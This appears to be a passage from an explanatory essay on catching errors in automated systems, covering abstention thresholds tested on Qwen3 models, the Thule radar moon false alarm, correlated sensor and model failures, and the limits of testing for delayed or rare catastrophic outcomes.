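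With the larger model, the same test was too strict. The procedure rejected an update that would have improved the sorting of financial tweets by 2.5 to 7.5 points, so it reached 79.9 percent, while the alternatives reached 80.3 to 81.2 percent. Eighty examples are too few to confirm such a gain. If an update corrects nine of the 80 answers and spoils five, accuracy rises by 5 points, but a useless update that changed 14 answers would do at least as well by chance 21 percent of the time.

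Each task also had a new abstention threshold, chosen using 160 labeled examples and a target error rate of 10 percent. The results below come from one training run per language model.

| Task | Qwen3-0.6B: coverage | Qwen3-0.6B: selective risk | Qwen3-4B: coverage | Qwen3-4B: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 64.5% | 11.6% | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| Banking77 | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Financial tweets | 1.2% | 40.0% | 7.3% | 27.3% |
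| CLINC150 | 44.5% | 4.5% | 67.0% | 3.5% |

The new thresholds worked well on CLINC150, but the system still declined every message in Banking77. The high error rates on tweets are based on very few answers (about five for the smaller model and 22 for the larger one). Saeed and colleagues call certification on 160 examples fragile. They also state that no guarantee is possible for shifts that have not yet occurred, so the procedure needs labels from each new situation before it can provide one.

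### Evidence from another source

A second sensor or a physical check can sometimes expose an error before anyone learns the right answer. At Thule, the radar could have briefly paused its transmissions to test whether its echoes came from nearby objects. Echoes from missiles within its range would have stopped almost at once, while echoes from the moon would have continued for 2.6 seconds. The check works for any distant object, so the designers would not have needed to think of the moon. But somebody would have had to suspect that an echo might belong to a much earlier pulse, and the check would have helped no more with satellites than the actual repair did.

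Independent evidence is especially valuable for errors that otherwise leave no trace. A metal detector under the road keeps no record of the bicycles it misses. Suppose the city adds a push button for cyclists. Because the button does not depend on metal, each press without a signal from the detector records a miss. Engineers can then count the misses and decide whether to replace the detector.

Two sources help much less if a single cause can mislead both. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false alarm in one of 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm together in one case in a million. But suppose that 1 percent of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that always affects both. If p is the false alarm rate and s is the share of false alarms with a common cause, the rate of joint false alarms is approximately

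sp + p².

With p = 0.001 and s = 0.01, this gives 11 in a million, so a small shared weakness makes joint false alarms 11 times as frequent. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness would not remove the ten in a million that the weakness causes.

Smith noted that fault-tolerant computers cope well with broken hardware but do nothing to improve the software that runs on them. If several machines run the same faulty program on the same data, they will all give the same wrong answer. Different language models can also share errors. Saeed and colleagues cite Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that fast decision models and larger language models used as judges tend to make mistakes on the same items. Sending a difficult case from one to the other therefore adds less evidence than their separate error rates suggest.

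The correction also has to reach the system. According to Smith, when people first recognized the problem with the moon, an attempt to override the system failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

### When outcomes are late, rare or catastrophic

Some outcomes take years to arrive. If a hospital predicts two-year survival for 50 patients a week, it makes 5,200 predictions before it knows the outcome of the first. An adaptive threshold can't respond to a new scanner during that time. Gibbs and Candès left delayed outcomes as an open problem. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) examines updates that have to work with late outcomes. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adds a limit on how many unfinished cases a system can track. When the system reaches that limit, it has to drop some cases and never learns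 from them.

Sometimes the system receives an outcome only if it requests one. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the learner either outputs a prediction set and receives no feedback on whether the set contains the correct label, or requests that label. The aim is to limit both errors and requests while keeping the sets small.

Rare errors are a different problem, because even a long record without one proves little. To show with 95 percent confidence that an error occurs in fewer than one in a million cases, engineers need about three million cases without an error. Showing that a continuously operating system makes a catastrophic error less than once a century would take about 300 years of operation without one. Conditions would also have to stay the same throughout, which is unrealistic over 300 years.

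Missile warning systems have produced many false alarms that engineers could learn from. But since no attack ever came, engineers never found out whether the repaired radars at Thule would have missed one.

Smith pointed out that people usually accept a program because it has worked reliably in its real setting for some time, and they expect some failures along the way. He thought a proof of correctness could at best supplement that experience, not replace it. Star Wars could never go through such a trial, because the trial would require a nuclear attack, and simulated attacks were no substitute. He also suggested looking for ways to slow the weapons themselves through treaties. Slower weapons would leave more time to discover that a warning was false while recovery was still possible.
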